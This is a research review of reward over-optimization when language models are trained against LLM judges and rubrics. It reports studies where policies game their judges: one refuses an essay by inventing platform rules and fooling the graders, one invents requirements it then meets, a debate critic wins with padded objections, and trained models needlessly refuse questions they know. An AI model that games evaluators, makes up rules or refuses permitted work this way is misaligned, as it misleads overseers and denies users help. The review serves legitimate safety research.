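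In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%, and the gap between the two judges widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score peaked at 67.5% around step 200 and had fallen to about 46% by step 600. The smaller models showed the same pattern:

| Policy | Medicine: best | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: best | Science: steps 400–600 |
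|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

The collapse in science was severe but easy to notice. Late in training, the policy's answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit, so a developer who tracked only answer length would have seen that something was wrong. The decline in medicine was smaller and would have been harder to spot without a second judge.

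By step 600, GPT-4o-mini passed 89.5% of criteria on the 8-billion-parameter model's science answers, while the reference judge passed 46.0%. In both medicine and science, GPT-4o-mini accepted about 80% of the criteria that the reference judge rejected and rejected almost none that the reference judge accepted. If the reference judge is treated as correct, GPT-4o-mini's J was about 0.14 in medicine and 0.19 in science, compared with about 0.6 on the untrained policy of Mahmoud and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the policies and questions differ, but it fits the prediction that training removes only the mistakes a judge catches. However, J was still positive while quality was falling. The argument that a positive J is enough assumes one right-or-wrong verdict per answer, but here each answer earns credit on many criteria.

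These runs also give reason to doubt that a maximum reward protects a policy. A rubric reward cannot exceed 1, and between steps 400 and 600 the 8-billion-parameter policies averaged 0.98 on their medical training prompts and 0.95 on their science ones, but these high scores did not stop the decline. A cap removes the incentive to exaggerate further only if the judge reserves full marks for good answers. GRPO also magnifies the small differences between near-perfect scores.

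### Training steps and KL divergence

The curves have the same general shape as those of Gao and colleagues, but both rubric papers plot scores against training steps, while the 2022 formula uses √KL. How far a step moves the policy depends on settings such as the learning rate, which was about four times higher in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs than in Yang and colleagues'. The similar timing of the peaks, around steps 200 to 250, may therefore be a coincidence.

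If KL divergence grows throughout a run, a curve that peaks when plotted against steps also peaks when plotted against KL, although its shape can differ. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a version of this for best-of-n and similar ways of choosing among samples.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a fit of the 2022 formula to policies trained on rubric rewards. The two papers do not report KL values at their checkpoints, so the formula cannot be fitted from their figures. The values of α and β for a rubric judge are therefore unknown. The most encouraging finding of 2022 was that β shrinks smoothly as the reward model grows, and no measurements show whether the same is true of judges.

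One small study does report KL next to true accuracy. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features such as citations, legal jargon and length. Its over-optimization curve covers three early checkpoints of a 476-step run:

| Step | KL divergence (approximate) | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
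| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

Accuracy falls from one checkpoint to the next, with no initial rise. Three points from 84 test questions are too few to fit a curve, and the KL values are so small that they may be averages per token, in which case they can't be compared with the 2022 values. The reward also had little to do with correctness, unlike a medical rubric. But the result is a reminder that a rise and fall is only one possible shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that under an imperfect proxy, true quality can also improve throughout, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the behavior that training favors.

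### A newer scaling law

Theory has advanced since 2022, though mainly for trained reward models. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects their curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and lets the policy move by a KL divergence of at most K. The average gain in true reward then satisfies

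gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The two terms inside the minimum are separate limits:

- A policy that stays close to its starting point cannot concentrate on very rare, very good responses. Picking the best of n random responses requires a KL divergence of roughly log n and gains roughly σ√(2 log n), so a budget of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K).
- M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data reveal nothing about any other response. Even perfect use of the comparisons is therefore no better than picking the best of about 2pM responses.

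The second limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. With σ and p both set to 1 for easy arithmetic, the gain is at most 3.77 with 600 comparisons and at most 5.16 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the maximum gain by 37%. With 600 comparisons, moving the policy beyond a KL divergence of about 7 cannot raise the maximum gain further.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data term by training proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. When the labels were clean, the highest true reward reached with each amount of data M grew in line with √log M, with an R² between 0.97 and 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for the exact √log M form is weaker than the evidence that growth is slow.

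The law sets a ceiling on true reward but does not explain why it falls. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), true reward can stay level indefinitely, and it declines only if the proxy gives higher scores to worse responses. The law is also hard to apply to rubrics, because a general-purpose judge has not learned the task from a known number of comparisons, so there is no M to put into the formula. Aouad and colleagues optimized by choosing among or reweighting sampled responses, and they leave policy training for future work. It may still be true of rubrics that a judge's verdicts contain limited information about quality, and that optimizing beyond that limit cannot help.

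### How solid the evidence is

All the reference judges in these experiments are language models, and they could be wrong about the fall. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion verdicts per domain, using macro-F1, which weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, about the same as agreement between human graders on HealthBench. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored just over 80, and the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge therefore matches the experts about as well as the panel does, but some of its close agreement with the panel may come from shared mistakes. The weak judge trails by only a few points on fixed answers, although its exploitation rate became about three times as high in training.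 The experts graded answers by older GPT-4 models, so the test doesn't establish how well the panel grades a policy trained to score well with a judge.

Yang and colleagues argue that a biased reference judge could not create the pattern by itself. A judge that always scores ten points too low shifts the whole curve down and leaves the peak where it was. They acknowledge that this argument covers only constant errors. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 marks down long lists more than patients would, its scores will fall as answers fill up with lists, regardless of any change in their medical value. Neither paper includes human grades of answers from different stages of training, which would test this directly.

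*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), from a different team, supplies some of the missing checks. It trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters against another judge, Doubao-mini, with three random seeds each. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate physician-agreed criteria, not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The loss occurred with every seed and at both sizes. An evaluator from the training judge's model family measured a smaller loss, so a reference judge that resembles the training judge probably understates the damage. These figures compare only the start and end of training, so they do not show a peak. The paper attributes the loss more to the way rubrics add up criteria than to the judge's errors.

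Its science results give less reason to trust model evaluators. When two judge models compared the trained and untrained models' science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing and dialogue. A finding that rubric training made science answers worse can therefore depend on which model judges them.

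Another weakness is the small number of runs. Mahmoud and colleagues had one run per setting, and Yang and colleagues had one for every setting without the remedy. When Yang and colleagues repeated a 4-billion-parameter medical run that used the remedy, the two late scores differed by 3.1 points, about as much as the 3.0-point fall in the 8-billion-parameter medical run. Taking the best of 30 checkpoints as the peak also exaggerates a fall, because the highest score is usually partly luck. Each medical fall is therefore only suggestive, but the evidence is more convincing because all three model sizes declined. The science falls of 16 to 22 points are too large to be this kind of noise. The two papers are not independent replications, because they share an author, Yunzhong He, and both used prompts from the RubricHub collection and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

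The policies are also small by current standards. In the largest, with 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate rose but the fall did not appear within 400 steps, and nobody repeated the science runs at that size. A more capable policy could genuinely satisfy more criteria and have less to gain from the judge's mistakes, but it could also be better at finding those mistakes. We can't tell from these runs which effect is stronger.

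### Stopping before the fall

Stopping training near the peak avoids the damage, and this is a good practical answer to much of the evidence above, but it is hard to know when to stop. In every main run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score was highest at the last or second-to-last checkpoint, so a developer could not have used it to detect the decline. A developer can detect it with a reference judge. Yang and colleagues paid 20 times as much per input token for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as for GPT-4o-mini. That price rules out using Sonnet to grade every training response, but not to grade a test set every 20 steps.

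Stopping early still means accepting a lower peak. On HealthBench, the best checkpoint trained with the weak judge achieved about three-quarters of the gain eventually reached with the strong judge. The peaks also came very early. Yang and colleagues' 600 training steps covered the prompts about 1.3 times, so the reference scores peaked before the policy had seen every prompt once. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the HealthBench score peaked after about two passes. Early stopping makes a weak judge usable, but it gives up the long optimization that made exact checkers so productive.

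A KL penalty does not seem to be a good substitute. Mahmoud and colleagues used a small one, and their runs still declined. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with a judge that did not reason before giving its verdict, and every policy showed similar reward hacking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that a stronger penalty protected scores on the physicians' criteria only when it stopped the policy from learning. Both results agree with Gao and colleagues' 2022 findings.

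Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. It measures how differently the policy answers when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint:

1. Put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric in view.
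3. Calculate it again for the same answer without the rubric.
4. Subtract the value with the rubric from the value without it, and average over all answers.

If the average log-probability is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap is normally negative, and its absolute value estimates the per-token KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it. A gap near zero means the policy has become almost as likely to produce, without the rubric, the answers it would produce with it.

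The method works because language models can follow a rubric much better than they can guess it. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when its instructions included the rubric and 0.25 when they didn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The answers written with the rubric in view also stayed good throughout training, so they are a stable target. Useful training moves the policy toward them, while learning to exploit the judge's mistakes does not.

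In the weak-judge runs, the gap moved toward zero until the middle of training and then stalled or reversed. With the strong judge, it kept moving toward zero until the end. In all four main runs, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's best score. For the three policy sizes trained with the weak judge in medicine, stopping at the gap's best value would have given a panel score at most 0.13 points below its peak. Relying on the training judge to decide when to stop would have given a score between 0.45 and 1.81 points below the peak.

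Within each run, the gap and the panel's score correlated at 0.91 or higher. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated these stopping points after the runs had finished, using a small set of their own runs, so the signal still needs to be tested by using it to stop training. It also depends on the rubric describing a good answer. Judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers even to those of the policy trained with the strong judge, and in that run the gap was still closing at the last checkpoint.

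## Does a stronger judge remove the fall?

Mahmoud and colleagues saw no fall when they trained against a strong judge. This fits the hopeful view that judges will become safer to train against as language models improve. A judge can also reason before grading, which usually makes the grade more accurate. If both trends continue, a judge's errors might eventually become as rare as an exact checker's.

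Experiments from 2026 partly support this view, since larger judges usually delay the fall and make it smaller. But in one prominent study, the fall disappeared because the policy had learned to fool both the training judge and the reference judge.

### Judges that reason before grading

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026) tests directly whether reasoning makes a judge safe to train against. The researchers, at Meta and Yale, used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and proceeded as follows:

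1. The reference judge reasoned at length about roughly 164,000 responses to general requests and scored each from 0 to 9.
2. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores. Some of these training judges gave a score immediately. Others, of up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and then practiced matching its scores through reinforcement learning.
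3. The training judges supplied the reward for three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) over as many as 1,200 steps of GRPO.
4. The reference judge scored the policies on 1,000 new requests throughout training.

Judges without reasoning reproduced the 2022 pattern, with most policies eventually getting the maximum score from their training judge. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it.

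The reference score never fell with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. It rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Accuracy on fixed responses can't explain the difference from judges without reasoning, because the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning did (85.9 against 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement).

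The researchers then read about 100 of the responses and found the same strategy throughout. In one example, a user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The Llama policy refused, and its response claimed that platform rules forbade writing essays. It then added a line announcing the end of the response, praised its own refusal, and made up a rule banning this exact request. The reference judge gave the refusal a 9, reasoning that the rules disallowed the essay. The judge's instructions already included a warning against manipulation, and adding warnings about this trick didn't help.

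The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline's, the Llama policy won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. That put it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, but it scored only 39.1% on hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It invented extra requirements that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's. The two Qwen policies scored much lower, so the starting model matters.

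The researchers also varied the judge:

| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, about 980 tokens of reasoning | 89.3 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | lower on average |
| 8B, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | more severe reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | rose and fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | rose and fell |

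The last row is discouraging for rubrics. There, the 14-billion-parameter judge used rubrics that the reference judge had written for each request. With them, it agreed with the reference judge more closely than any reasoning judge in the table did, but policies still learned to exploit it.

The researchers conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning. But a judge that learns to reason like the reference judge may also learn the same mistakes, so a policy could exploit both judges in the same way. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, so at least part of the weakness is common to models from different training runs.

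### What a rising reference curve can show

Suppose the training judge's score is T = Q + S + E_T and the reference judge's score is R = Q + S + E_R. Q is true quality, S is an error that both judges make, and the E terms are errors that only one of them makes. The gap between the scores is then

T − R = E_T − E_R.

Quality (Q) and the shared error (S) both cancel out of the gap between the judges' scores. A widening gap shows that at least one judge has become less accurate, but a gap that stays small shows only that the judges agree. The reference score R can rise because either Q or S rises, so a reference curve that never falls is weak evidence of improvement unless there is reason to think S is small. This also applies to Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge, which was the same gpt-oss-120b, although their panel of three other models makes an unnoticed trick less likely.

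The problem also complicates the best evidence against reasoning judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies to write stories. Each policy wrote two stories per prompt, a judge picked one, and training made that story more likely relative to the other. The reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes.

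Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, at every size, than judges that answered immediately. But the immediate judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings, according to the reference judge. When the policy and judge had 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained against the immediate judge peaked at a rating of 961 (on a scale like the one used in chess). The policy trained against the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. At that step, the policy trained against an off-the-shelf version of the same reasoning judge was rated 542, even though that version was much less accurate on fixed pairs. Partly trained reasoning judges could also be better to train against than fully trained ones.

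One study finds that reasoning helps, and the other that it usually hurts. In both, the judges that did best were built most like the reference judge. The Meta and Yale team's reference judge reasoned, and the winning judges had learned to copy its reasoning. Raychev and colleagues used a reference judge that answered immediately, and the winning judges shared its format and kind of training. Errors shared with the reference judge could explain both results, though the studies also differ in task and training method. Raychev and colleagues caution that their ranking depends on the reference judge, and a limited check with a different one was inconclusive.

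Their finding on judge size is less contested. Larger judges that answered immediately trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

### Do judges keep pace with policies?

Better judges make training safer even as policies improve if exploitation depends on the quality of the judge itself, but if it depends on how far the judge is ahead of the policy, improving both together does not make training safer.

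Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these possibilities with 12 pairings of judge and policy on grade-school arithmetic. The judges saw a solution but no reference answer, and replied yes or no without reasoning. Wang measured how far each one was fooled with

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

where FPR is the judge's false-positive rate and FPR₀ is its value before training. An h of 0 means that the judge accepts no more wrong answers than before, and an h of 1 means that it accepts all of them. The table gives h late in training for a policy of 0.5 billion parameters, which began with 33% of held-out problems right:

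| Training judge | h, steps 101–150 | Problems right at step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1B | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 0.98 | 9% |
| Llama, 3B | 0.83 | 11% |
| Qwen, 3B | 0.82 | 25% |
| OLMo, 7B | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama, 8B | 0.67 | 30% |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.37 | 33% |
| None (answer key as reward) | – | 32% |

Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less. Across families, size was a poor guide to h, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For this small policy, the best judge prevented the fall in accuracy, but neither it nor the answer key produced a clear gain. For a policy of 1.5 billion parameters, the answer key raised accuracy by about 5 points, but no judge produced a detectable improvement.

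Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance contradict the idea that the gap determines the pace. In one, the pairing with the larger gap in the judge's favor reached an h of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training also tended to be fooled less by the end of it (rank correlation −0.69). But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. The only judge smaller than its policy solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the most important case, a judge clearly less capable than the policy, remained untested.

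In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that level and peaked at 72.6%, so a judge can train a policy to outperform it. Then the policy's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. A policy trained with an even weaker judge exploited that judge faster.

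The researchers' remedy is debate, in which a second copy of the policy criticizes each solution before the judge decides. The critic's reward is one minus the solver's. The critic improves along with the solver, so the judge gets better help as its task gets harder. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on exact answers, and stayed near its peak for many more steps. An additional round of debate made up for the loss from using a weaker judge.

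Debate also gives the policy a new way to exploit the judge. In early experiments the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they expect critics to exploit the judge without some such restriction. They also cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training raised accuracy but the critic won with spurious objections.

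### Why several judges can share one mistake

Another way to strengthen judging is to require several judges to agree. This works well if their mistakes are independent. Three judges that each accept 10% of wrong answers would then unanimously accept only 0.1% of them.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found much less benefit. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered arithmetic questions, judged its own answers without a reference, and trained on the ones it accepted. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou also had Llama and Gemma judges assess the answers. Before training, all three judges accepted 44% of the wrong answers. In the run with the smallest increase, all three accepted 55% after training. Training used only the Qwen judge, but it produced errors that the other judges also accepted more often.

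Given their individual acceptance rates, the three judges would have unanimously accepted 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% after if their mistakes had been independent. The judges therefore made many of the same mistakes from the start. By the end, each judge accepted so many wrong answers that independence would have helped little. Using the unanimous verdict as the reward made matters worse. The three judges came to accept 73% of wrong answers, and a larger judge outside the group went from accepting 56% of them to 85%.

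Changing the judge's procedure worked far better. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. Instructing it to recompute the answer had left the rate at 71.9%. This method requires that the judge can solve the problem and match the answer exactly, so it doesn't yet apply to a memo or a story.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer with little reasoning. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a policy that is usually right has less to exploit. When the policy could reason normally and got 84% right before training, the gap was under 9 points.

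### How a judge's doubt becomes a refusal

Judges can also share a tendency to reject correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs in which two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered short factual questions from memory. An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

At their default setting, judges accepted many wrong answers and the policies rarely learned to abstain. The researchers therefore also tried stricter thresholds. In the table, true reward is the reward recalculated with correct verdicts on new questions, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column covers capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama knew before training:

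| Grader during training | True reward | Known capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Llama) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen 9B judge, default | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen 9B judge, accepting 50% of answers | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen 9B judge, accepting 35% of answers | 69.0 | 98% |

Even training on the answer key did little to help the policies judge which of their answers to new questions to trust. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule for the untrained one: sample 32 answers to each question and abstain on the questions where they agree least. Across both policies and three sets of questions, policies trained on the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it. A grader's knowledge of individual answers corrected only about one in a hundred answers to new questions.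 A judge's mistaken acceptances also mostly did not carry over to new questions, which is encouraging for the use of imperfect judges.

The judge's uncertainty about a whole category did carry over to new questions. Only 12 of the 750 training questions concerned former states whose capital Llama got right, and the strictest Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. It rated these answers as probably correct, but at this setting it accepted only answers above 98%, and it gave Rome a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic. Llama could get more reward on such questions by saying "I don't know", and it could recognize the category in questions it had never seen.

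To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of questions about new former-state capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. It had not forgotten the capitals, because it got 94% of the refused ones right when the researchers blocked "I don't know".

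A jury of five judges did not solve the problem. Its majority vote separated right from wrong answers better than its members did, but at the strictest setting it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the policies refused to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they had known. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote corrects a wrong rejection only if most of the judges accept the answer. A looser jury would have rejected fewer of the 12 answers, but the researchers did not train with one.

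With Sonnet as the judge, there were no such refusals, so a much stronger judge helped even though using more judges had not. An answer key can also cause refusals. On one set of questions, string matching against the key rejected more than a third of correct answers, and four of six Qwen runs ended with the model replying "I don't know" to everything.

The policy's own answers were a good substitute for both. Yue and Vance rewarded whichever answer at least 20 of 32 samples from the untrained policy had agreed on, and rewarded only abstention where no answer had that much support. Policies trained this way earned a true reward within 0.2 points, on average, of those trained with the answer key, and they declined to answer about a tenth of the questions about capitals. The method needs some labeled questions to set the threshold, and it depends on samples being identical, which is possible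 for short answers but not realistic for stories. All of these results concern short factual answers, and an attempt to find the same effect in a different refusal task was inconclusive.

### The cost of judging

An exact checker uses almost no computation compared with the policy it grades, but a reasoning judge can use at least as much as the policy. In each full run of the Meta and Yale experiments, four machines with eight processors each trained the policy and four more ran the judge for about 120 hours. The judges that reasoned most wrote about 23 times as many tokens per grade as those that reasoned least. Comparing responses in pairs made training about six times slower, because a group of eight responses has 28 pairs. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge for eight separate verdicts on every solution and averaged them.

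Many developers can afford to double the hardware, but the expense is harder to justify over the very long runs that exact checkers allow. A developer training its most capable model also has no stronger model to use as a judge. It can use an older model, as Kenton and colleagues did to imitate this situation, or the same model, as Zhou did. In both experiments, the policy learned to exploit the judge.

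## Can the rubric itself be made safe to optimize?

A stronger judge can correct mistakes in applying a rubric, but not omissions in the rubric itself. The reward's total error therefore has two parts:

reward − true quality = judge error + rubric error

Judge error is the difference between the reward and the score a perfect judge would give with the same rubric. Rubric error is the difference between that perfect judge's score and true quality. Mahmoud and colleagues' curves from training show only judge error, because their training judge and panel graded with the same rubrics. In the second half of the paper, they measured rubric error by removing the rubric.

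### The same judges without the rubric

The three panel models compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On 432 prompts, neither comparison ended in a tie. On 304 of these, the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it, while the reverse happened on only eight.

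In the rubric-free comparison, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's longer answers covered more of the topic but contained more errors and padding. This was the run in which the training judge's and the panel's scores stayed close throughout, so a developer watching only them would have seen steady improvement.

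However, Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges in the rubric-free grading to include conciseness among the qualities they rated, to pay special attention to factual errors, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions describe the trained model's weaknesses quite closely, so the 78.4% partly reflects a second, shorter rubric with different priorities. Patients may well share those priorities, but no patients or doctors rated these answers. The three judges did agree with one another, each preferring the untrained model on 68% to 73% of prompts.

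Judge quality still mattered. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. The strong judge cut the loss by more than half in both domains, but even the policy trained with it on science won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model.

The conflict was also much milder on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics. Excluding ties, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 57%. The trained model gained about ten points on HealthBench's own score during training, but its overall rubric-free rating fell slightly, by 0.24.

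### Why rubrics mostly list what to include

A rubric writer can list the facts in one good answer but has no comparable source for a list of faults. An answer can be misleading, overconfident, off topic or wrong about any of countless details, and the writer would have to guess which of these faults the policy will develop later in training.

The rubrics reflect this difficulty. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for their 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and over half of that went to specific assertions, such as the one about plasma volume in pregnancy. Criteria that require a response to leave something out carried 8.6%, with 3.6% for containing no errors and 5.0% for avoiding a named fault, such as inventing eligibility rules. HealthBench was more balanced,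 at 76.1% and 22.5%.

With about 26 criteria per prompt, the average criterion carried about 4% of the weight. Adding one more fact to an answer therefore raised the score about as much as keeping the whole answer free of errors. Because the verdicts are yes or no, once an answer contains one error, further errors don't lower its score on the criterion for being error-free.

During training, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers (25.6% to 60.4%), which a policy can satisfy by adding the same advice to see a doctor to every answer.

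This explanation for the decline in quality is plausible, but the evidence for it is only correlational. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt from different points in training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). However, the number of criteria met and answer length both increase during training, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. The share of claims that were incorrect showed practically no correlation (−0.01), so longer answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. Scores on the criteria that explicitly require correctness even rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%, which fits poorly with the fall in rated correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing the cause directly by reweighting the criteria or adding negative ones.

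### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Rubrics also give the same reward to any two answers that meet every criterion, even if one is much better. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that mistakes at the top of the scale cause most overoptimization, and supports the claim with a theorem.

The theorem measures quality by percentile among the starting policy's responses, so a response at 0.9 is better than 90% of them. The proxy also ranks these responses, possibly in the wrong order. Let q(u) be the true percentile of the response that the proxy places at percentile u. If training maximizes the proxy with a KL penalty of strength λ, the chance that the trained policy's response beats one from the starting policy is

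win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/λ) du / [λ(e^(1/λ) − 1)]

The KL divergence depends only on λ, not on the proxy's errors, which allows a fair comparison between proxies at the same distance from the starting policy.

The factor e^(u/λ) determines which mistakes matter. At λ = 0.1, the tenth of responses that the proxy ranks highest gets 63% of the total weight, and the lower half gets less than 1%. The table applies the formula to a perfect proxy, one that reverses the order of the worse half of responses, and one that reverses the order of the better half:

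| KL divergence | Perfect proxy | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 1.30 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 2.91 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

Both flawed proxies order exactly three-quarters of random pairs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test could not tell them apart. Yet training with one is almost as good as training with a perfect proxy, while training with the other makes results improve and then decline. Zhang and colleagues calculate that training with a proxy that misgrades most responses can still approach the best possible result at moderate KL if the proxy ranks the top 10% correctly.

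The theorem assumes that a proxy's score depends only on true quality, so equally good answers get equal scores. Judges that favor length or a warm tone break this assumption. The formula also gives the most weight to whatever the proxy ranks highest, which may be a terrible answer. Ranking the top correctly therefore includes keeping bad answers out of it. If a judge gives full marks to "{", better distinctions between good and excellent answers won't help.

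To improve rubrics at the top, Zhang and colleagues refine them by comparing strong answers:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. Stronger models than the policy write candidate answers.
3. A judge scores the candidates with the current rubric and selects the top two.
4. GPT-4.1 looks for what distinguishes these two answers and adds it to the rubric, as a new criterion or a more precise version of an old one.
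5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat with the revised rubric.

In one example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The new criterion required saying that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer said so.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the varied set from several strong models.

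| Rubric used in training | Health: win rate | HealthBench | Finance: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% |
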